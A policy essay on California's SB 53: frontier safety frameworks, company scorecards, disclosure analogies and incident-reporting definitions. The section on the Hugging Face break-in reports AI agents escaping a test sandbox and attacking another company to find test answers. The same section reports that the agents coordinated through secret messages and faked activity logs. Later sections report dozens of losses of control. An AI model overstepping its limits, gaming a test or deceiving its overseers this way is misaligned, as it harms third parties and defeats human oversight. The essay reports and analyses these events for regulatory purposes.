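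Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, doubt that mandated disclosure often works, because it asks so much of the lawmakers who choose the facts, the companies that explain them and the people who are supposed to use them. Many of their examples involve ordinary people faced with loan papers or medical consent forms. Frontier AI frameworks are an easier case in one respect, because specialists read them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed more than 100 pages of frameworks and wrote over 100,000 words to explain their scores. For these documents, it is more useful to ask what a diligent reader can find out.

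### Two thresholds for hacking ability

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counts at least 12 companies that had published or announced frameworks by November 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, sets out extracts and summaries of the leading frameworks side by side in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Two of them handle one item on SB 53's list, the capability threshold, differently. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, before SB 53 passed, and Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework from April 2026, after the law took effect. Both companies call the level at which a model needs stronger safeguards "High" and the level above it "Critical".

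Under OpenAI's framework, a model has High cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. According to the Future of Life Institute, the framework does not clearly link this definition to particular tests or scores.

Meta starts from three catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity. It rates a model High if releasing the model could contribute substantially to a scenario that leads to one of them. In an earlier version of the framework, which Stelling and colleagues quote, one outcome was a fully automated break-in to a large company's network protected by best security practice. For two of the outcomes, Meta scores the model on a suite of simple challenges and moves on to a more complex suite if the model does well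 enough. A model that scores below the threshold on the simple suite counts as "moderate or lower". For the third, Meta describes how it would design an evaluation but sets no specific threshold.

Meta's approach gives an outsider more to check, because anyone with the model's score can see whether the company put the model in the right band. But a reader still has to know whether a model that fails the simple challenges could be dangerous when a skilled person uses it. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), an expert panel credited Meta's earlier framework with the only outcome-based thresholds in the industry but thought Meta had set its trigger for safeguards too high. A layperson could have noticed the thresholds but would have struggled to tell that the trigger was too high.

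To see how OpenAI applies its definition, a reader has to turn to the report on a particular model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers a coding model whose release set off a dispute over whether the company had followed its framework. OpenAI used three tests:

- professional-level "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model has to exploit a flaw to find a hidden piece of text
- CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications, which OpenAI used to measure consistency
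- Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks that OpenAI built itself, in which the model has to carry out an attack from start to finish.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI treated it as High, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model met that level. OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient, because each leaves something out. For instance, the simulated networks have no defenders who might notice and interrupt an attack.

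An outsider with the right skills and access to the model could rerun CVE-Bench, but not easily Cyber Range. OpenAI itself ran only 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 challenges because of technical problems. One of OpenAI's own security experts decided which puzzles counted as professional level. OpenAI had found the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, too inconsistent to count as High, yet that model scored 87% on CVE-Bench and its successor scored 90%, results OpenAI calls comparable. The three-point difference hardly explains the different classifications, so other evidence presumably mattered more, such as the Cyber Range results and the judgment of OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group and its leadership, who review the results together.

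| | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in words | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking | Could contribute substantially to one of three catastrophic outcomes |
| Scores in the framework | No clear link to tests or scores | Simple suite, then complex suite, for two of the three outcomes |
| What an outsider can check | Results in the model's system card, and the public test by rerunning it | Whether a known score matches the band that Meta chose |
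| What depends on the developer's judgment | Whether passing the tests amounts to the ability defined | Whether the suites are hard enough, and the whole of the third outcome |

Competitors' models also affect both thresholds. Meta's Critical level covers, among other things, a model that could "uniquely" enable an attack, so a model may no longer qualify once a rival releases a similar one. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards to account for the risk that other companies' models already pose, if it says so publicly, does not raise the overall risk and keeps its safeguards stronger than theirs. It is sensible for a company to consider its rivals' models, but a reader then has to understand the whole industry's models to judge one company's decision.

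### Harms that anyone can compare

Readers without technical knowledge can compare the size of the disasters each company is trying to prevent. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic uses essentially the same figures in its Frontier Compliance Framework, and xAI uses more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Google DeepMind distinguishes severe harm from significant harm but doesn't define either in detail.

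OpenAI's written framework addresses disasters far larger than the ones SB 53 describes. It may still be adequate under the law, because a model that reaches the framework's High threshold could presumably also cause smaller disasters. But the difference is worth asking the company about, and a legislator or journalist could notice it without knowing how to train a model.

Anthropic publishes two relevant documents, and a reader who consults the wrong one could easily misjudge what the company has promised. The Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most extreme dangers, such as threats to human existence, while the Frontier Compliance Framework uses the term in a sense close to its legal meaning. The compliance framework applies mainly to models that Anthropic releases. It also covers some internal uses, and Anthropic was still developing separate procedures for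 others.

Omissions are harder to spot than redactions, which developers have to describe and justify. The law mostly asks for descriptions and summaries, so a company can leave out a great deal without redacting anything. Some omissions are reasonable. For example, OpenAI has not published one of its sets of questions on biological threats. This keeps the answers out of models' training data and makes the test more trustworthy, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are any good.

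Security is the hardest area for an outside reader to judge. The Future of Life Institute did not try to grade how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose enough about it. The institute also had to assume that companies' official reports were true.

### What graders have found

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the research nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers used criteria they call aspirational. An imaginary company that copied the best provision on each criterion from any of the twelve would score 54%, three times the median.

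The companies lost many marks for vague wording. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and most used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" for actions as serious as pausing development. Nine scored zero on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified.

Two companies also made their frameworks vaguer during the study. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at a model that substantially accelerated AI research, giving double the 2020–2024 rate as an example. In the next version, it replaced the example and dates with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". xAI replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it "may" do so. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a reason for any material change, which should make unexplained changes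 riskier.

A high score in this study shows that a framework covers a topic, but not how well. The researchers acknowledge that a company could score well on a capability threshold that is set too high to catch a dangerous model. Scoring therefore requires careful reading and knowledge of risk management, but leaves out most of the questions that need builder expertise. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

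Graders can disagree about the same company. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The SaferAI team says the scores differ because it graded only the promises in frameworks, and other graders also counted things like safety research and reports on individual models. An investor or official trying to learn which company was safer would get a different answer from each project.

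*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured disclosure more broadly, including what companies reveal about their training data, computing power and users. It rated 13 companies on a 100-point scale, using reports the companies submitted or, for six of them, information the researchers gathered. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

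The researchers had changed many of their indicators and added new companies, so the fall is not an exact measure of how conduct changed. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing how much computing power it used for training. Five of the most important American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ranked in the middle. The researchers suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

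Wan and colleagues found that companies usually published the results of tests for capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. They also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the answers may score well from memory, so a reader who doesn't know the overlap cannot be sure what a score means.

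The index also shows that grading can change what companies publish. For the 2024 edition, the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and on average each company released new information on about 17 of the 100 indicators. Together with other changes, this raised the average score from 37 to 58. The gain did not hold, and the added disclosure may or may not have made any model safer.

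### Before and after January 2026

SB 53 took effect between two editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, which allows a rough comparison of scores before and after. For the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), eight experts graded companies on evidence up to 8 November 2025. For the summer edition, seven experts used evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table gives overall scores, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, for the five companies in both editions that had published their own frameworks.

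| Company | Safety frameworks, before | After | Information sharing, before | After | Overall score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | A- | B+ | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | B | B- | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | B- | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D- | D+ | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | D+ | D | C | D | 1.17 | 0.65 |

After the law took effect, Meta's grade rose and xAI's fell, while the top three companies' grades barely changed overall. The larger changes may partly reflect whether the companies cooperated with the graders. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI answered the institute's survey only for the winter edition and Meta only for the summer one.

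Small changes in grade mean little. Alibaba Cloud's grade for safety frameworks rose from F to D-, although the company still had not published one. Two reviewers had left the panel and one had joined, and each reviewer could weigh the indicators differently. The institute also added two indicators on current harms, which affected the overall scores.

There is better evidence that the law affected the documents themselves. The Future of Life Institute reports that companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It lists revisions by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in March or April 2026. Nobody can separate California's influence from that of the European Union, whose code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for more specific thresholds than SB 53. The reviewers found that some of the fuller frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent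 audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain limits. The promises were public, so outsiders could see this, and several reviewers criticised the companies for it. Public criticism did not prevent these changes, and SB 53 does not forbid them. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic explained at length why it had dropped its promise, which helps readers judge the decision but gives them no power to reverse it.

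### Toxic chemicals and restaurant grades

Disclosure has a longer record in other fields. In 1986, the United States Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, which requires factories to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release. The law does not limit those releases, but reported releases fell by roughly 45% between 1988 and the late 1990s.

Investors seem to have helped. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the government first published the figures. That loss gave managers a reason to care about the figures. Neighbours and environmental groups could also use them to complain about a particular factory.

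How much pollution fell is less certain, because other environmental rules became stricter in the same period and companies estimate many of the figures themselves. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared reported air emissions with readings from government monitors and found that large reported drops did not always appear in those readings. The comparison was possible only because someone other than the factories was measuring the same chemicals.

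The evidence on restaurants has changed even more. Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display in 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. For years, scholars cited this as one of the clearest successes of disclosure.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) repeated the analysis with better data and methods and found no support for the health benefit. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before Los Angeles began grading, so illness there would have fallen afterwards anyway. The same apparent effect appeared in other southern counties, which had not changed their grading.

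Restaurant grades are well suited to disclosure because government inspectors assign them, any customer can understand them at the door, and choosing another restaurant is easy. If their effect on illness is still doubtful, a framework that a company writes about itself, for readers who mostly cannot act on it, deserves considerable scepticism. It may still be useful to a legislature or a court, which can act on information in ways that a diner cannot.

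### Would a standard form help?

Safety frameworks are hard to compare because they have no common unit or layout. By contrast, factories report toxic releases in pounds per chemical and restaurants receive letter grades, so anyone can compare two factories or two restaurants. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, from the governor's working group, recommended that companies publish information according to clear standards developed by policymakers. SB 53's findings, reprinted by AGORA, call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law sets no common tests or format.

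A standard form would probably make disclosures easier to read, but standardisation alone does not explain why disclosure succeeds or fails. The toxics inventory and the restaurant grades are both standardised, yet the evidence for an effect is stronger for the inventory. The disclosed figure also has to track the harm. Pounds of a chemical are an imperfect guide to danger, since some chemicals are far more toxic than others, but they do measure pollution. A restaurant's grade, by contrast, reflects what an inspector saw on one visit.

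Numbers in AI frameworks can have the same weakness. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, identifies xAI and the start-up Magic as unusual in relying heavily on benchmark scores. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had not tied its numerical limits to particular threats or said which safeguards would follow if a model crossed them. A reader could therefore tell that a model had exceeded xAI's limit, but not how dangerous the model was or what the company would do.

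A fixed test would also go out of date quickly. Between April 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI introduced its simulated networks, replaced its set of hacking puzzles after some became trivial, and added new scenarios several times. If a legislature had written the April 2025 tests into a standard form, the scores it collected would have been nearly useless within a year or so. Keeping the form current would take people who understand why a test has stopped working.

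Other parts of a form would mostly be ordinary drafting and need much less expertise. The state could require every developer to state in deaths and dollars the harm it aims to prevent, name each test, give the pass mark and who ran the test, and say what will happen if a model fails. Developers could also have to list the changes in every new version and mark which sentences are promises and which describe things they may do. These requirements would have exposed many of the gaps that SaferAI needed 65 criteria to document. Choosing a sound pass mark would still require people who have tested frontier models, most of whom work for the developers.

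## Incident reports and the problem of defining them in advance

Unlike a published framework, which describes what a developer plans to do, an incident report describes something that has gone wrong. Companies cannot report everything that goes wrong with their models, so lawmakers have to decide beforehand which events matter. Apart from that difficulty, incident reports seem easier to require than frameworks, because each report concerns one event and the developer usually has most of the facts.

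Deciding in advance which incidents must be reported is partly a technical forecast. A legislature that asks only for reports of injuries assumes that the important warnings will involve injuries. In an industry with a long accident record, officials can check this assumption against past disasters. California's legislature had little to check it against when it passed SB 53 in 2025, and less than a year later there was a major warning that the law did not capture.

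### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers four kinds of event, which in plainer words are:

1. someone gets at a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury
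2. a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
3. a frontier model gets out of control and causes death or bodily injury
4. a frontier model deceives its developer in order to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.

The second kind depends on the law's definition of catastrophic risk, so it presumably requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

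The first three kinds all require harm, which officials can usually recognise without knowing how a model works. Only the fourth can cover a warning sign before anyone is hurt, but it requires far more builder expertise. Whoever applies it must decide whether the model was deceiving its developer, what the evaluation was meant to elicit, and whether the episode makes a catastrophe more likely. The exception for evaluations has a sensible purpose, since developers deliberately try to elicit deception when they test their models. If they had to report every test that elicited it, they might run fewer tests.

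A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police rather than the Office of Emergency Services. CSIS notes that the EU's code of practice also varies its deadlines by severity.

The report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer may add to it later. Developers can submit reports confidentially through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the office will send the Legislature and the governor anonymised totals each year from January 2027. The law's penalty clause covers large developers that fail to report but does not mention smaller frontier developers, who have the same duty.

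SB 53's whistleblower chapter defines a critical safety incident more broadly. The definition applies to foundation models in general, including those below the computing threshold, and the first kind of incident it lists includes tampering with or theft of weights that causes only property damage or loss. But the chapter uses this definition only to identify the employees it protects. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and the developer loses $200 million, but nobody is injured. The whistleblower protections would probably cover an employee whose job was to prevent such thefts, but the company would have no duty to report the theft. The drafters evidently chose not to use the broader wording for the reporting duty.

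### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from attacking other systems. It confined them to a test environment that was supposed to be cut off from the open internet. The models found a way out, reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company.

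The California State Assembly's background paper for legislators, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and announced the breach on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI publicly connected the attack to its own test. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected other customer-facing material.

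In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed them to carry out. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board where agents left one another secret messages. About 700 joined the attack, and some agents faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI limited the investigators to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

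### Did the break-in count?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The office did not explain in either statement how it applied each part of the definition. The table compares the public facts with all four parts.

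| Kind of incident | What happened | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights causing injury | Agents broke into computers at two companies | Any reported theft of weights, and any injury |
| Catastrophic risk that comes true | Models carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded control | Deaths, injuries or damage on anything like the required scale |
| Loss of control causing injury | OpenAI lost control of its models | Any injury |
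| Deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | Agents faked logs and exchanged secret messages | Possibly nothing |

The office was clearly right about the first three kinds. If the legislature had included property damage in the third, as it did for weights in the whistleblower chapter, the break-in might have qualified.

The fourth kind is harder to rule out. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception aimed at defeating the developer's controls. KQED reported that it expressly excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion seems narrower, since OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking. OpenAI could reply that any hacking test encourages a model to get around obstacles, but faking a log to mislead OpenAI's own staff goes beyond the task it set.

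The remaining condition is that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. One could argue that it did, because hundreds of agents attacked an outside company while some of them falsified the records humans would use to catch them. One could also argue that it did not, because the agents were trying to cheat on a test and did limited damage. The law gives no method for choosing between these views. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues in its proposed amendments to SB 53, published alongside LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, that a developer cannot make this judgment with confidence.

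Officials may not have looked closely at the fourth kind. The California State Assembly's paper for the hearing summarised the duty as covering death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and left out deception. Snow also spoke before METR and Redwood Research had published their findings about the logs. If the incident was reportable, OpenAI's 15 days, counted from its own announcement, ended by 5 August at the latest. The company therefore had to decide whether the definition applied while the state lacked much of the evidence it needed to dispute that decision.

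Senator Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong but did not think the work was finished. By September he was more critical, telling Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the incident because it gave the state several ways to act. He also joined the legislators behind the New York and Illinois laws in calling the agents' behaviour a "warning shot" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

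Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the Department of Technology's yearly review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

Legislators' limited understanding of AI is at most part of the reason for the gap. Some people with builder expertise had foreseen this sort of event. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that their work there included studying what would happen when models could cheat their way through the infrastructure they run on. The legislature added the actual-harm requirement for some kinds of incident in September 2025 to address opponents' concerns, and better technical advice might not have prevented that.

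### Eighty losses of control

The Hugging Face case became public because the victim noticed it and OpenAI chose to explain it. Other incidents may have attracted less attention. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Bonta also accused the company of refusing to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

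Xinhua sets these allegations beside a report published on 26 August, in which OpenAI acknowledged that its models had got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI said it was isolating its tests more thoroughly, tightening internet access and adding monitoring. It also said the July incident had not affected customer data or the operation of its products. The report came before the lawsuit, so it does not respond to the count or explain the difference between 80 and 27.

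OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report any of the 80 incidents to the state, because a loss of control in testing is reportable only if it causes injury or fits one of the other kinds of reportable incident. The count also doesn't measure severity, since an agent that briefly reaches a forbidden website and an agent that attacks a hospital could each count as one loss of control. The state obtained the figure through the attorney general's investigation, not through its reporting system for AI incidents.

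Even with a better definition, developers would report only the incidents they notice. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control in July only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The California State Assembly's paper describes how Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models when it reviewed old evaluations after OpenAI's disclosure. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, so a developer that monitors its models poorly may never have to report. LawAI proposes also requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, which would make it harder for them to benefit from not looking.

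The high thresholds also make it hard to tell whether companies obey the rule, because a developer with no reportable incidents and a developer hiding one would both file nothing. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

### Narrow and broad definitions

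A narrow definition is easy to apply but gives companies a reason to read its limits literally. Wei and Heim (2026) describe an example from data security in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which studies reporting in nine American industries. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws. Encryption was a sensible technical sign of safety, but lawmakers had not anticipated that thieves might take the data along with the key needed to decrypt it. Companies did not report such breaches. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

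Broad definitions have different problems. If the threshold is low, the agency may receive more reports than it can read and have trouble finding the serious ones. If the wording is vague, companies can decide for themselves that an event does not qualify. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers exploited unclear federal rules on which documents about safety defects they had to hand over. One manufacturer denied that a problem was related to safety and later recalled vehicles because of it.

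Whether incident reports overwhelm an agency depends on its staff as well as on the definition of an incident. Eighty reports from one company would hardly overwhelm a state office, even if several other developers sent as many. But someone would have to recognise which of the 80 suggested a new ability to evade control and which came from a badly configured test. A broad definition therefore requires less foresight from legislators, but the people who read the reports need more builder expertise. In the Carnegie Endowment's report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how to triage incident information among the choices that will shape California's management of AI risk for years.

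The European Union's AI Act covers some incidents that SB 53 does not. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office. These include the death of one person or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack.

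It is less clear that the Act required OpenAI to do so. LawAI explains that legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI products with a particular use, then applied it to general-purpose models without adapting it. "Property" in the Act seems to mean physical objects, which the agents did not damage. The Commission has tried to fill this gap with guidelines that count "serious cybersecurity breaches" as serious incidents, and the code of practice that OpenAI signed uses similar wording, but neither document is binding. The Act may also not cover an incident that involves only internal models, because it mainly applies to models on the EU market. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, was also involved.

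OpenAI apparently did not tell the AI Office about another incident in May, in which its agents flooded a public software registry for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. The European rules therefore seem to have led to one report that California's did not, but they left the developer considerable room to decide which incidents were serious. Wei and Heim note that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to report any "illegal content", a broad category that has little to do with whether a model has escaped control.

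LawAI proposes that California instead list events that a developer can observe, and make them reportable whether or not they cause harm. The list would include unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a cyberattack by a model acting on its own, and a model's circumvention of its developer's controls. This list would have covered the Hugging Face attack without requiring anyone to estimate catastrophic risk. Some judgments would still be difficult. For example, a coding agent that edits a file it was instructed to leave alone has arguably circumvented a control, and such small violations might be so common that reports of them would make the important ones hard to find. LawAI would also let the Office of Emergency Services add categories by regulation, so that correcting a mistaken forecast would not require a new statute.

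### Near misses

Aviation avoids some of this difficulty by using more than one reporting system. Airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Aviation workers can also submit voluntary reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, including on near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Because workers can report whatever worries them, legislators do not have to predict which near misses will matter.

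Near misses are useful mainly because there are so many of them. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. A regulator that waits for serious harm misses most of this evidence. In one AI near miss, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. According to KQED, OpenAI disclosed this the day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, which was not strictly a near miss because a company suffered a break-in.

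The aviation system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim attribute its success partly to its being run by NASA, which has no power to punish airlines. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the FAA generally cannot use them in enforcement. The FAA also involved the industry early in the design. Copying this arrangement does not guarantee success. American railways have a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined it, and some later left because they thought it ineffective.

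AI may resemble the railways more than the airlines in this respect. AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information. The industry also has almost no labour unions, whereas in aviation unions help run some of the other voluntary programmes. Wei and Heim also warn that if AI companies cooperated with their regulator as closely as airlines do with the FAA, they could gain too much influence over it.

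SB 53 lacks the protection that encourages people to report in aviation. It exempts incident reports from public records requests but does not stop the state from using them against the company that sent them. A number OpenAI gave to investigators soon appeared in a lawsuit, which may make other developers less willing to report. That is a reason to keep reports meant for learning separate from investigations meant to assign blame, as Wei and Heim suggest, though the public also has an interest in holding a company responsible when its agents attack someone. A voluntary system would also need analysts who understand frontier models well enough to learn from the reports. NASA had decades of experience with aircraft when it took on aviation reports, but no state agency has comparable experience with frontier AI.

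### California's attempt at a wider definition

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

On 18 September, Governor Newsom of California signed *Executive Order N-9-26*. He told the state's Government Operations Agency to consult the Office of Emergency Services and national experts and recommend changes to AI safety law by 16 November. The agency was to consider a new definition of critical safety incidents that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and cover those that large developers had recently reported. This would correct the current definition's failure to anticipate the recent incidents. But a definition built around recent break-ins could miss the next kind of warning, unless it is broad or an agency can revise it quickly.

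The recommendations the governor released on 18 November include expanded incident reporting, and the expert advisers included Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) describes the recommendations as a blueprint for state legislation, so they do not change what developers must report now. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on a bill when he takes office in January 2027 (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). Until the Legislature acts, California requires developers to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face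 only if it causes enough harm or meets the disputed test for deception.

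## Holding developers to frameworks they wrote themselves

A developer has to follow its published framework all the time, so the state can in principle act before a model hurts anyone, whereas incident reports are due only after something has gone wrong. Under SB 53's penalty clause, which AGORA reprints, a large frontier developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" owes a civil penalty. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect it.

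Suppose a company promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test each new model for biological risk, then skips the test to meet a launch date. Before 2026, the company would have broken only a voluntary promise. Now the Attorney General can sue, and has to prove only what the company promised and what it did, not that the model was dangerous or that the test would have caught anything. Enforcing a clear promise therefore takes little builder expertise.

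SB 53's good-faith exception covers false statements but not failures to follow the framework, so a company that honestly misread its own framework could still owe a penalty. The amount depends on how severe the violation was.

### Reasons to promise less

It is easier to prove that a company broke a promise when the promise is clear. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes a case from August 2025, before SB 53 took effect. xAI published a framework in which it promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

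Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety promises, and is not a neutral observer. But anyone could compare the two numbers. If a company did the same today, the Attorney General would have a fairly simple case, and a cautious lawyer might advise the company to leave the number out of its next framework. The Future of Life Institute has urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk, but SB 53 gives Anthropic a legal reason to keep them qualitative.

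A company can also keep its detailed promises in a document the law does not cover. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher calls the compliance framework significantly thinner because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. A company may separate the two for an innocent reason, such as wanting to set goals it is not sure of meeting. But the separation means the state cannot enforce Anthropic's more detailed commitments as a framework.

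SB 53 limits this strategy because its ban on false statements applies wherever a developer describes how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic may not falsely claim to be keeping a promise in its voluntary policy, although it may drop the promise.

When a promise is clear, developers face pressure to conclude from their measurements that it hasn't been triggered. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have required Anthropic to slow down while competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. Legal penalties add to the pressure, because finding that a model has crossed a threshold now creates duties that a court can enforce.

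Finally, a company can change its framework, and SB 53 sets no waiting period before it can act on the change. A developer could apparently raise a threshold, release a model under it the same day, and publish the new version and its justification up to 30 days later. In the meantime, outsiders would be comparing the release with a framework the company no longer used. The law requires a justification but sets no standard for a good one, so the main deterrent is embarrassment. Some freedom to amend is necessary, because a framework that nobody could correct would soon bind companies to obsolete tests.

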